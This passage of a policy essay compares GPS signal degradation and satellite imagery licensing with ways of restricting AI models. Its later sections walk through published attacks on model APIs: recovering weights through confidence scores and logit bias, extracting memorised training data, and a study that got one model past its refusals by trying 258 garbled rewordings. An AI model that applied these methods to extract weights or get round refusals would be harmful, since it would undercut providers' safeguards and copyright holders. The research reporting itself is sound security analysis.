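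The government also had more power over GE than it has over most AI companies. It had paid for the core, and GE needed a license to send it to France, so officials could demand royalties, a delay and a locked room. They have much less leverage over a company that trains a model with its own money and serves it from American data centers.

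## GPS offers the public a weaker signal, 1983 to 2007

GE sold airlines a complete engine and hid only how it made the core. The US military instead gave everyone in the world a free Global Positioning System (GPS) signal, made that signal worse on purpose, and kept a better one for itself. Civilian users soon learned to remove most of the deliberate error, and in 2000 the government stopped adding it.

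### Two signals from the same satellites

GPS has about 24 satellites, and each one constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs distances from three satellites to find its position, and a fourth satellite to correct for the error in its own clock.

A receiver times the signals by matching a code from the satellite against its own copy. The civil code is 1,023 bits long, while the military code runs for a week and has about 6 trillion bits. In *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) explained that the military code is more accurate and harder to jam (drown out with radio noise). The government encrypts the military code, so only receivers with a secret key can use it. The encryption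 also makes it very hard for an enemy to fool a military receiver with a fake signal.

The military planned for civilian GPS users from the start. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* cites the 1973 order that created the program, which said its designers should consider civil needs, and notes that civilians were already using GPS receivers before 1983. Many accounts instead credit President Reagan with opening GPS to civilians after September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed 269 people. About two weeks later, the White House (1983) promised GPS to civilian aircraft once the system was working, which it expected in 1988. The promise mattered mainly as an assurance to airlines and foreign governments. In 1991 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and offered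 the civil signal to the world's airlines free of charge for at least ten years, starting in 1993.

### An error added on purpose

The designers of the civil signal expected it to be accurate to 100 meters at best, but tests in the 1970s achieved 20 to 30 meters. Defense officials did not want to give an enemy that accuracy, so they developed Selective Availability, which added errors to the signal, and switched it on in March 1990. With these errors, a civil receiver's horizontal position was within about 100 meters of the truth 95% of the time. Military receivers with the right key could remove the errors and had a specified accuracy of about 21 meters.

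According to the National Academies, the satellites produced the error by varying the timing of their clocks and broadcasting slightly false information about their orbits. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by 100 billionths of a second makes the satellite seem 30 meters nearer or farther than it is.

Within five months the government needed to turn the error off. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and American troops had to navigate a desert with few roads or landmarks. According to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*, the Army owned only 500 demonstration receivers at the time. The Pentagon hurriedly bought about 13,000 civilian receivers from two companies, and close to 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial ones. With Selective Availability on, these would have been as inaccurate for American soldiers as for everyone else.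 Officials therefore switched it off until July 1991 or, according to the National Academies, set it very low. They lowered it again when U.S. forces entered Haiti in 1994.

### How users removed the error

Selective Availability had a basic weakness because it gave nearby receivers almost the same error at the same moment. Someone who knew one receiver's exact location could measure the error there and send it to the others, a method called differential GPS.

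Suppose surveyors have established that a station is 21,000,000 meters from a satellite. The satellite's clock error adds 60 meters to every distance that receivers measure, and the atmospheric delay adds another 8. The station therefore measures 21,000,068 meters, and it broadcasts an instruction to subtract 68 meters from distances to that satellite. A ship some way off is 21,030,000 meters from the satellite. The atmosphere there adds 9 meters, so the ship measures 21,030,069. It subtracts 68 and is left with an error of one meter. It then does the same for the other satellites in view and calculates its position.

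The station needed no secret key and didn't have to separate the deliberate error from the natural error. It also removed most of the natural error, so differential GPS could be more accurate than an undegraded civil signal. Pace and colleagues put its accuracy at 1 to 5 meters. Surveyors who tracked the radio wave instead of the code it carried could get within a few centimeters.

The military could make corrections go out of date by changing the error quickly, but it had agreed to limit how quickly because civilian users needed a usable signal. At the fastest change allowed, an error could drift about 20 centimeters from its predicted value in just under five seconds. Stations could keep up by sending new corrections every few seconds, and a radio link carrying about 100 bits per second was enough. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) calculated that with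 Selective Availability off, a correction for the satellite's clock would stay accurate to about 20 centimeters for 22 minutes.

Distance was a bigger problem. The error from false orbit data varies by location, so a simple correction worked well only within 100 to 200 kilometers of the station. Networks of stations could cover much larger areas, and companies were already selling such services in most of the populated world. US civilian agencies were also spending public money to remove the error that the military was adding. The Coast Guard was setting up stations to guide ships into harbor, and the FAA planned a network for aircraft at a cost of $400–500 million.

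### The argument over switching it off

The Pentagon still thought Selective Availability was useful. Its officials argued that an enemy was more likely to use the ordinary civil signal than differential GPS, because the ordinary signal took less skill. If an enemy did set up correction stations, American forces could find and destroy them, or jam their broadcasts.

The National Research Council committee was not convinced. A correction station was small and cheap, and a team could install one in less than an hour. It could transmit in short bursts at low power, which would make it hard to find. Anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could probably set up a station as well. Russia's own satellite system, GLONASS, also broadcast an open signal with no deliberate error. Accuracy of 100 meters was already enough to attack a city with chemical weapons. The committee recommended turning the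 error off immediately and jamming the civil signal in war zones instead.

Pace and colleagues agreed that differential GPS was making Selective Availability less useful, but they wanted to keep it as an option until the United States had consulted its allies and demonstrated other ways to deny GPS to an enemy. However, they calculated that GPS could make missiles such as the Scud 20–25% more accurate overall, and that most of this improvement was available even from the degraded signal, so the deliberate error did not seem very important. They also doubted that ending the error would increase receiver sales much, because most customers cared more about falling prices than accuracy. Lachow (1995), one of the RAND researchers, separately proposed in *The GPS Dilemma* that the United States offer to end Selective Availability in peacetime.

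Ramon Lopez of FlightGlobal reported that a study for Congress blamed Selective Availability for foreign doubts about relying on GPS. The National Research Council hoped that ending it might discourage other countries from building rival systems. Europe and China built them anyway, which suggests that Pace and colleagues were right that foreign users worried more about the American military's control of GPS than about the error itself.

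The text in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the public signal, after May 1, 1996, unless it submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. Congress seems to have wanted a plan for a replacement before it would accept that the error was still necessary. In 1996, President Clinton announced that he intended to end the practice by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points* (2000). He ended it after the first review, at midnight on May 1, 2000.

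Accuracy improved immediately. Half of all positions from the degraded signal had been accurate to within about 42 meters, and Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that officials expected this to shrink to 6 meters. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reported that one receiver in a government test had a horizontal error of 2.8 meters in the first few hours. By then GPS had more than 4 million users, and the White House expected the market for its applications to grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years, according to *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

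The government could still bring the error back, and Lopez reported in 2000 that the Pentagon had permission to do so regionally. An advisory board later warned that building the ability to add the error into the next generation of satellites would create mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced in September that President Bush had accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to stop buying satellites with this ability.

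### What took its place

The military replaced a worldwide error with the ability to jam the civil signal in a particular area. Encryption made this possible by limiting enemies to the civil code, which the satellites broadcast on only one frequency, while American forces could use the military code on a second frequency as well. The National Academies therefore saw even more reason to keep the military code encrypted once the civil signal became accurate.

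By jamming the civil signal, American forces could make it harder for their own receivers to start working, because the military code is so long that receivers normally found the civil signal first and used it to locate the military one. The National Research Council recommended receivers that could find the military code directly, and thought troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years. Later satellites added a new military signal, M-code, which puts most of its power on either side of the civil signal's frequency, so jamming one interferes less with the other.

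The United States also restricted some receivers. From 1991 companies could export ordinary civilian receivers without a special license, but military receivers and anti-jamming antennas remained under the rules for weapons. Those rules also covered receivers that could work above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, so manufacturers programmed civilian products to stop giving positions under those conditions, which ballistic missiles reach but cars do not. The limit is in the receiver, so it does not stop someone who can build their own. It also does not affect most cruise missiles, which fly lower and slower. Pace and colleagues considered cruise missiles the most serious future threat from GPS-guided weapons.

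### Weaker public versions of AI models

An AI company could also sell the public a weaker model and reserve a stronger one for the government, as some proposals from 2024 onward suggest. Users might be able to undo the weakening, depending on how the company did it.

If the company puts a filter in front of its best model, or trains the model to refuse certain requests, the underlying ability is still there, just as Selective Availability covered up an accurate signal without removing it. Users can look for a way around the restriction, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it. The company can fix the filter, but it has to keep doing so for as long as it sells the model.

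A smaller model, or one with less training, is harder to restore because it never had the missing ability. Users can still improve it with outside help, such as by having it attempt a problem a thousand times and keeping the answer that passes a test. This should work best for tasks like programming, where a computer can check the result. Differential GPS similarly depended on a station whose true position was known. Running a weak model many times would probably help much less with questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how a foreign government will react in a crisis.

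The military GPS code stayed useful even after the civil signal became nearly as good, because it was harder to jam or imitate and still worked where American forces had blocked the civil signal. A protected government version of an AI model could stay useful in the same way. It might guarantee access during an emergency, or give people the government has vetted a version without the public model's filters. If the government model's only advantage is somewhat greater capability, that advantage will last only until public models catch up.

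The Gulf War also shows that officials may not have the better version when they need it. Soldiers used commercial receivers because those were available in large numbers. If government employees come to rely on commercial AI models in the same way, weakening the public version will weaken their tools too.

Weakening the product would also cost an AI company more than it cost the Pentagon. The civil GPS signal was free, so the Pentagon lost no sales by degrading it, but an AI company's customers can switch to a competitor.

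## The United States licenses satellite imagery, 1992 to 2026

The US government has controlled commercial satellite photographs for more than thirty years, much longer than the ten years the Pentagon spent degrading the public GPS signal. The controls are now much looser. Only governments used to take detailed pictures from orbit, mostly with secret spy satellites. Since 1992, American companies have been able to take them under licenses that can limit what they photograph and sell.

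### From spy satellites to a licensed business

The government put images from its Landsat satellites on sale in 1972, but they were too coarse to show much of military interest. In 1986 France began selling images from its SPOT satellite with a resolution of ten meters, meaning each pixel covered a square of ground ten meters on a side.

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, anyone subject to American jurisdiction needs a license from the Commerce Department to operate a private imaging satellite. The current text, in the United States Code's *Land Remote Sensing Policy* (2023), requires companies to operate in a way that preserves national security. They must also offer images of a country's territory to its government on reasonable terms. Commerce can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for violations and ask a court to stop its operations. Commerce may not refuse a license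 to protect an existing company from competition.

For two more years, the government discouraged companies from selling high-quality images. President Clinton changed this in March 1994 with Presidential Decision Directive 23. A memo to Clinton, published with the directive in the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), explains why. The Commerce Department thought the industry could be worth $5–15 billion by the turn of the century, and defense companies needed new customers. France, Russia, China and Japan already had space industries, and several other countries were developing them. As the technology spread, fewer spying techniques remained truly sensitive, so officials found it harder to justify keeping them off the market.

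Under the directive, officials were to look favorably on any satellite if images of the same quality were already on sale somewhere in the world, or soon would be. Each company had to keep a year's record of what it had told its satellites to photograph, and to send its data in a format the US government could read in a crisis. The White House was more cautious about allowing sales of the technology itself, because it did not want to help other countries build their own systems.

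In September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take one-meter images.

### How each control works

A resolution cap limits how much detail a company may sell. A car about 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers roughly 8 pixels in a one-meter image, 32 at 50 centimeters and 130 at 25 centimeters. Halving the pixel size quadruples the pixel count, and an analyst who could only count vehicles may begin to tell what kind they are. In 2014 the Commerce Department eased its cap for ordinary photographs from 50 to 25 centimeters. Some American satellites could already take images sharper than 50 centimeters, and their owners had been blurring them before selling them.

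Users of the degraded GPS signal could measure the error and subtract it, but a customer with a blurred photograph can recover very little of the missing detail because the company never sends it. To get around a resolution cap, the customer has to buy a sharper picture from someone else.

Customers still get the full image after a delay. The delay protects things that move, such as ships and troops, much better than it protects buildings. It barely affects some customers, but it may make the picture worthless to a reporter trying to check an official account of yesterday's air strike.

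Shutter control is a government order to stop collecting or selling images of a place for a limited time. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides when an order is necessary, and the Secretary of Commerce issues it. Under the 1994 directive, cabinet members who disagreed could appeal to the president. The current regulations, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations, require companies subject to these orders to be ready to comply at any moment. The companies must be able to encrypt their transmissions with keys of at least 256 bits, and they must give officials immediate access to check compliance.

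A 1996 US law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, lets the government license satellite images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than what commercial sources already sell. The limit therefore has to loosen when more detailed images go on sale. According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, it is the only limit in US law that protects a particular country, and officials eventually eased it from a resolution of 2 meters to 0.4 meters.

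### Buying the pictures instead of banning them

The government has never formally issued a shutter control order, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. It had an obvious opportunity in October 2001, when the United States went to war in Afghanistan and Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Instead, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all of the satellite's images of Afghanistan, so nobody else could buy them.

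The purchase also avoided a lawsuit. News organizations use satellite images to report on wars, so an order to withhold the images could amount to a prior restraint, meaning the government blocks publication in advance. American courts are very reluctant to allow this. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

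The government's best reply is that a shutter order applies to satellite companies, not newspapers. According to CJR, this largely insulates such orders from a First Amendment challenge. The company also accepted the condition when it took the license, and the Outer Space Treaty obliges the United States to supervise private activity in space.

This reply seems strong when the government orders a company to stop photographing a place, since that order governs how the company operates its satellite. It is weaker when the company already has the pictures and the government forbids it to sell them to a newspaper. The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein over his encryption code in 1999 objected that officials had too much discretion over who could publish, and a court might say the same about a vague or indefinite shutter order. But a court can't rule unless there is an order. A purchase leaves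 nobody with an obvious right to sue, but it worked in 2001 only because there was just one satellite to buy out.

### Rules that depend on what others sell

By 2020 the government could not have bought out the market. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles these licenses, explains how the agency came to rewrite its rules. There were 25 American licenses in 2006 and 73 active ones by 2020. There were about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and foreigners had launched or planned more than 250 since then. Operators of American radar satellites, which can see through cloud, could not sell images finer than half a meter, while some foreign competitors were selling them at 24 centimeters.

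In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites by how much risk they posed. Companies objected that nearly all satellites would fall into the high-risk group. Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020) reported that the Pentagon was especially worried about radar that could track targets on the ground, and that the draft would have banned companies from sending radar data outside the United States.

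The final rule relies on foreign availability instead. If a foreign company or any other supplier outside the licensing system already offers substantially the same data, the satellite goes in Tier 1 and its owner does not have to obey shutter orders. If only other licensed companies offer it, the satellite goes in Tier 2, where shutter orders apply. A satellite that can do something nobody else offers goes in Tier 3, and the government can add temporary conditions.

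Those conditions last for one year, and Commerce can extend them twice, by a year each time. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask for more time, and neither may delegate the request. Before Commerce imposes a condition, it is supposed to consider whether the condition would work and whether the government could protect itself in some other way. But it has to accept the Defense or State Department's answers as final, which limits its ability to act as a check.

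The rule treats two products as substantially the same if customers could use one in place of the other. Officials compare their resolution, the colors of light they record, how often each satellite can revisit a place, and other features. When a foreign competitor offers substantially the same product, Commerce can move an American satellite to a lower tier and drop the extra conditions.

NOAA argued that limiting American companies cannot stop harm that foreign satellites will cause anyway. Even if officials loosened each limit as soon as foreign companies matched it, American companies would be "no better than tied for first place." Some operators had arguably set up abroad because of the old rules. The temporary conditions were meant to give the military time to adapt, for example by hiding equipment, before other countries had the same cameras.

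In March 2025 the American startup Albedo launched a satellite designed to take 10-centimeter images, which would put about 800 pixels on the same car. According to the company's own account, *Clarity-1* (2026), only billion-dollar government systems had achieved this resolution before.

### Withholding images of wars, 2023 to 2026

The recent limits on war images that CJR describes all came about without a formal shutter order. Planet Labs and Maxar, the two main American suppliers to journalists, limited or delayed their images of Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with several unnamed satellite companies to restrict images of its territory, because it feared Russia would use them.

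Then in March 2025, after President Trump paused aid and intelligence sharing, the US government suspended Ukraine's own access to a platform that held unclassified commercial satellite images. The government had bought those images and was sharing them, so it didn't need any power over the satellite companies to cut off Ukraine's access.

The limits on images of the 2026 war with Iran began with Planet's own decision. The company operates more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. On March 6, about a week into the war, it announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the hold to fourteen days and expanded it to include Iran. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside the government and wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces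 and civilians.

On April 4 the hold became indefinite. Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the area. Planet would now release images case by case, if they were urgently needed or in the public interest. According to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, the company expected the restrictions to last until the conflict ended. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted access but told CJR that it had received no explicit request from the government.

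The government might have lacked the authority to order all of this. Tier 1 satellites were exempt from shutter control, and foreign companies sold many kinds of images by then. Planet's daily coverage was unusual enough that some of its satellites might not have qualified for the exemption. But officials did not have to settle the question, because the companies agreed to a request.

Withholding the images did not cut Iran off from satellite imagery. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American commercial images, and Iran had its own sources. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with imagery. Iranian media also published satellite photographs of damaged American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that *Washington Post* reporters located 128 of these photographs and checked 109 against free images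 from Copernicus, the European Union's civilian program. The reporters documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

Journalists and researchers lost the most, as they had to piece together older, blurrier or foreign images. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough to stop an enemy from using the pictures for targeting. He guessed that officials were also embarrassed by what the images had revealed. The government did not explain itself to CJR, so its motives are hard to judge, but Lair's point about the delay is a good one, since two-month-old images of a bombed building are of little use for aiming at a moving ship.

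The United States also reduced the supply of foreign imagery. After a US diplomatic request on May 26, EU foreign ministers agreed on July 13 to hold back Copernicus images of parts of the Middle East for 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). Copernicus normally publishes images within a few hours. Foreign availability therefore depends partly on diplomacy, at least among allies.

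In July Planet restored about 250,000 images taken since March 9, Кенер (2026) reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. The images showed damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites. By November the administration was again pressing companies to withhold images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani (2026) in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the Commerce Department's space office, objected that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

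### Why licensing outlasted the GPS error

Licensing lasted partly because the government had few companies to control, whereas the deliberate GPS error had to work against everyone who owned a receiver. Nobody can launch an imaging satellite without being noticed, and for years only a handful of American companies sold detailed pictures.

The government was also the industry's largest customer. A 2003 presidential directive that replaced Clinton's said commercial satellites could "potentially replace some existing U.S. Government capabilities," according to Internet News' *Private Satellite Imaging For the Public Sector*. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than half in 2025. A company with contracts like these has good reason to agree when officials ask for a favor. The government can therefore influence companies that the 2020 rule has freed from shutter control, and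 that influence is harder for a court or the public to examine than a written order.

This influence may weaken if the government uses it too often. After Ukraine lost access in 2025, companies including Vantor saw more foreign governments become interested in owning satellites. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with 25-centimeter resolution, built in partnership with the Finnish company Iceye. Kelevitch points out that buyers like these have mostly replaced their dependence on Washington with dependence on someone else, but American companies could still lose the sales.

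Finally, officials could relax the controls gradually. They could lower the resolution limit from 50 centimeters to 25, or lift limits on one kind of satellite while restricting another, without deciding whether the whole system was still worthwhile. They could adjust the GPS error too, but users had learned to remove it at any setting. This flexibility also makes the long survival of licensing less impressive, because companies have needed a license since 1992 but most of the original limits on what they may sell are gone.

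### What would count as resolution for an AI model?

To license AI models in the same way, a government would need a measure of how capable each one is. Engineers can calculate a satellite's resolution before launch from its camera and the height of its orbit. Resolution means the same thing for every company, and it does not improve after launch.

The computing used to train a model is almost as easy to count, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. If training methods keep improving as fast as they did from 2012 to 2023, a fixed cap would, after two years, allow models that would have needed eight times as much computing when the cap was set. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the limit on capability steady.

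Test scores measure ability more directly. But a model may be excellent at finding flaws in software and mediocre at biology, so a single score could hide the ability that worries officials. The score also depends on how testers use the model, because better tools or repeated attempts can raise it without any change to the weights. A company could therefore sell a model that scored below the limit in the government's test but exceeded it when customers used it.

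The 2020 imagery rule offers a more promising approach because officials look beyond resolution and ask whether a customer could use one product in place of another. For AI, they could ask whether a foreign model is about as good as the American one at a specified task, such as breaking into a well-defended network. If it is, restricting the American model would do little to protect such networks from a foreign government, though it could still help protect them from criminals who cannot get the foreign model.

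This comparison would go out of date quickly for AI models. The imagery rule gives officials a week to put a satellite in a tier and up to three years to adapt to a new capability. Satellites take years to build, so a tier can stay accurate for a while. But a rival can release a better AI model at any time, and when new models were restricted in 2026, the market could change within weeks.

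## AI models are rented instead of published, and queries reveal part of them, 2016 to 2024

The leading AI companies now keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell the answers, much as a satellite company keeps its satellite and sells only the pictures. OpenAI started doing this in 2020, after an awkward attempt to withhold a model in 2019.

### From publishing to renting

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It published a smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls the decision an experiment and concedes that other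 researchers could reproduce the model.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each, while selected partners studied the full model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, treats this as the precedent for the restricted releases of 2026.

In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modeling replicated it, and OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI published the full weights nine months after the first announcement, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding them had kept the capability scarce for about six months.

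Instead of publishing its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI opened an API to it in June 2020, at first as a free trial for invited users (The Next Web, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, most customers could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. In a later comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of stopping misuse. It and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware.

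None of these reasons was about keeping the model from foreign governments, but a classified model with public customers would need the same arrangement. It therefore matters how much the answers reveal about the model.

### Solving for a small model

Model extraction means working out a model's weights or design from its answers to queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried it in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* on services from Amazon and BigML, which let customers train small prediction models and query them online. The services returned a confidence value with each prediction, which gave enough information to extract the models.

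Suppose a lender's model uses two numbers, income and debt, to predict whether someone will repay a loan. Logistic regression, a common type of model, multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability with a standard formula. An attacker can reverse the formula to get the total from the probability. Entering zero for both income and debt gives the constant. Entering 1 and 0 gives the constant plus the first weight, and entering 0 and 1 gives the constant plus the second. Three queries therefore reveal the whole model. A logistic regression model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries.

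Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service in 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, and their copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. When they used only the predictions, without the confidence values, they could still copy several kinds of model with more than 99% agreement, but they sometimes needed 100 times as many queries.

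The weights of a large language model are much harder to solve for. The model has billions of them in many layers, and simple equations can't undo the nonlinear steps between the layers.

### The last layer of a language model

The final layer is an exception because no nonlinear step separates it from the scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the first exact information about a commercial language model's weights from its API.

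When a language model is about to choose its next token, it has boiled the prompt down to a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The final layer is a matrix, W, with one row of h numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies its row by the hidden vector, number by number, and adds up the results. If g is the hidden vector, the full list of scores is

s = W · g

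The vocabulary is much larger than h. One of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, produces 32,000 scores from h = 8,192 hidden numbers. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and how they vary together reveals h.

In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, the rows of W might be (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "fish". One prompt produces the hidden vector (2, 1), which gives the scores 2, 1 and 3. Another produces (1, 3), which gives 1, 3 and 4. The score for "fish" is always the sum of the other two. An attacker who sees only the scores can tell that just two of them are independent, and can infer from this that h is 2.

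With a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of scores and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors distort the count, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each direction. The real directions produce large values, while rounding errors produce tiny ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of large values stopped growing at 2,048 no matter how many more queries they sent.

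The same calculation recovers W, but multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. This is because different combinations of W and the hidden vectors can produce the same scores. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every number in the hidden vectors would leave the scores unchanged.

### Getting the scores out of an API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower any token's score to encourage or block particular words.

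Together these two features let an attacker work out the scores. Suppose an attacker adds 50 to the score of an obscure token, and the API then reports its log probability as 38 higher than that of the original top token. Without the bonus, the obscure token must have scored 12 lower. One query can measure four tokens this way, since the fifth place is taken by the token used for comparison. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, though an attacker who wants only the hidden size, h, needs the scores of slightly more than h tokens.

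With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

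OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the last two, and they deleted the data. But another group had found the same weakness independently and soon published an estimate of one of the withheld sizes. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the values drop off at around 4,600. Since designers usually choose powers of two, and faulty data can only push the count up, they guessed a width of 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, although some designs have many more.

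Google and OpenAI restricted customers' ability to use bonuses and see probabilities in the same API request in early 2024, after the usual 90 days' notice. By March 4, users in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* had noticed that bonuses no longer changed which tokens appeared in the list of probabilities.

This made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. An attacker who sees no probabilities can keep raising a token's bonus until the model picks it, and the size of that bonus shows how far the token's score was below the top score. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering a full list of scores this way would take about 800,000 queries. They knew of no way to recover the scores without the bonus feature, so removing it would have been a more complete fix, but some customers relied on it. Anthropic had never offered the feature,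 so its models were not exposed to this attack.

### What the attack could not reach

The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. The counting method fails on the next layer back because that layer lies behind a nonlinear step. The blog version of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) says the attack probably cannot be extended to a whole model, at least not directly.

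No known attack of this kind has recovered the full weights of a frontier model. This helps anyone who wants to sell a model and keep its weights secret, but new methods could change that, and the researchers expected more practical attacks. For now, a rival who wants the model's abilities can more easily train its own model on the answers (distillation) than extract the weights.

Even a partial leak can matter to a government that wants to hide which model it is using. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space of a model's possible scores works like a signature. They took a list of scores from one saved version of a small open model and found that it fit only that version, not the ones saved just before and after it. An outsider with full scores could therefore tell when a company had updated its model, and roughly how. If the scores changed but the signature did not, the company had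 probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. An outsider with full scores from both a secret model and its public version could also link the two if they shared a final layer.

### Text the model has memorized

A model's answers can also contain passages from its training data. Researchers call a text memorized if the model's weights store it in some form, and extracted if they get the model to reproduce it.

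Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), then looked for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second model did. Of the 1,800 most suspicious passages, over 600 were word-for-word copies of training data. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. Some of the copied text appeared in only one training document, although that document could repeat it many times.

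Chatbots can also reveal their training data, although they at first seemed safer because companies train them to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering and produce ordinary web text. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 passages that each had at least 50 tokens in a row matching text in a nine-terabyte collection of web pages.

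Newer models leaked much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, run in August and September 2025, that gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and an instruction to continue it exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers had tried 258 garbled versions of the request, then produced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter. Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

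Harry Potter is an extreme case because its text is repeated so often on the internet. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models memorize more as they get larger and as a text appears more often in their training data. A secret report that appeared only once in that data would be much harder to recover.

Some claims about memorization are also too strong. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some extra training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) objects that this figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled from generated text roughly 100 times as long as the book. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidences. Cooper still finds it plausible that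 extra training could expose a lot of memorized text.

The 37-word standard suits a copyright dispute, where the danger is wrongly concluding that a model copied text. It is too lenient for classified information, since the name of an agent or the location of a submarine takes only a few words, and a model could pass every one of these tests and still reveal a secret. However, a spy would have trouble knowing which answers were real. Nasr and colleagues could check theirs against the web, but nobody outside the government can look up a classified report.

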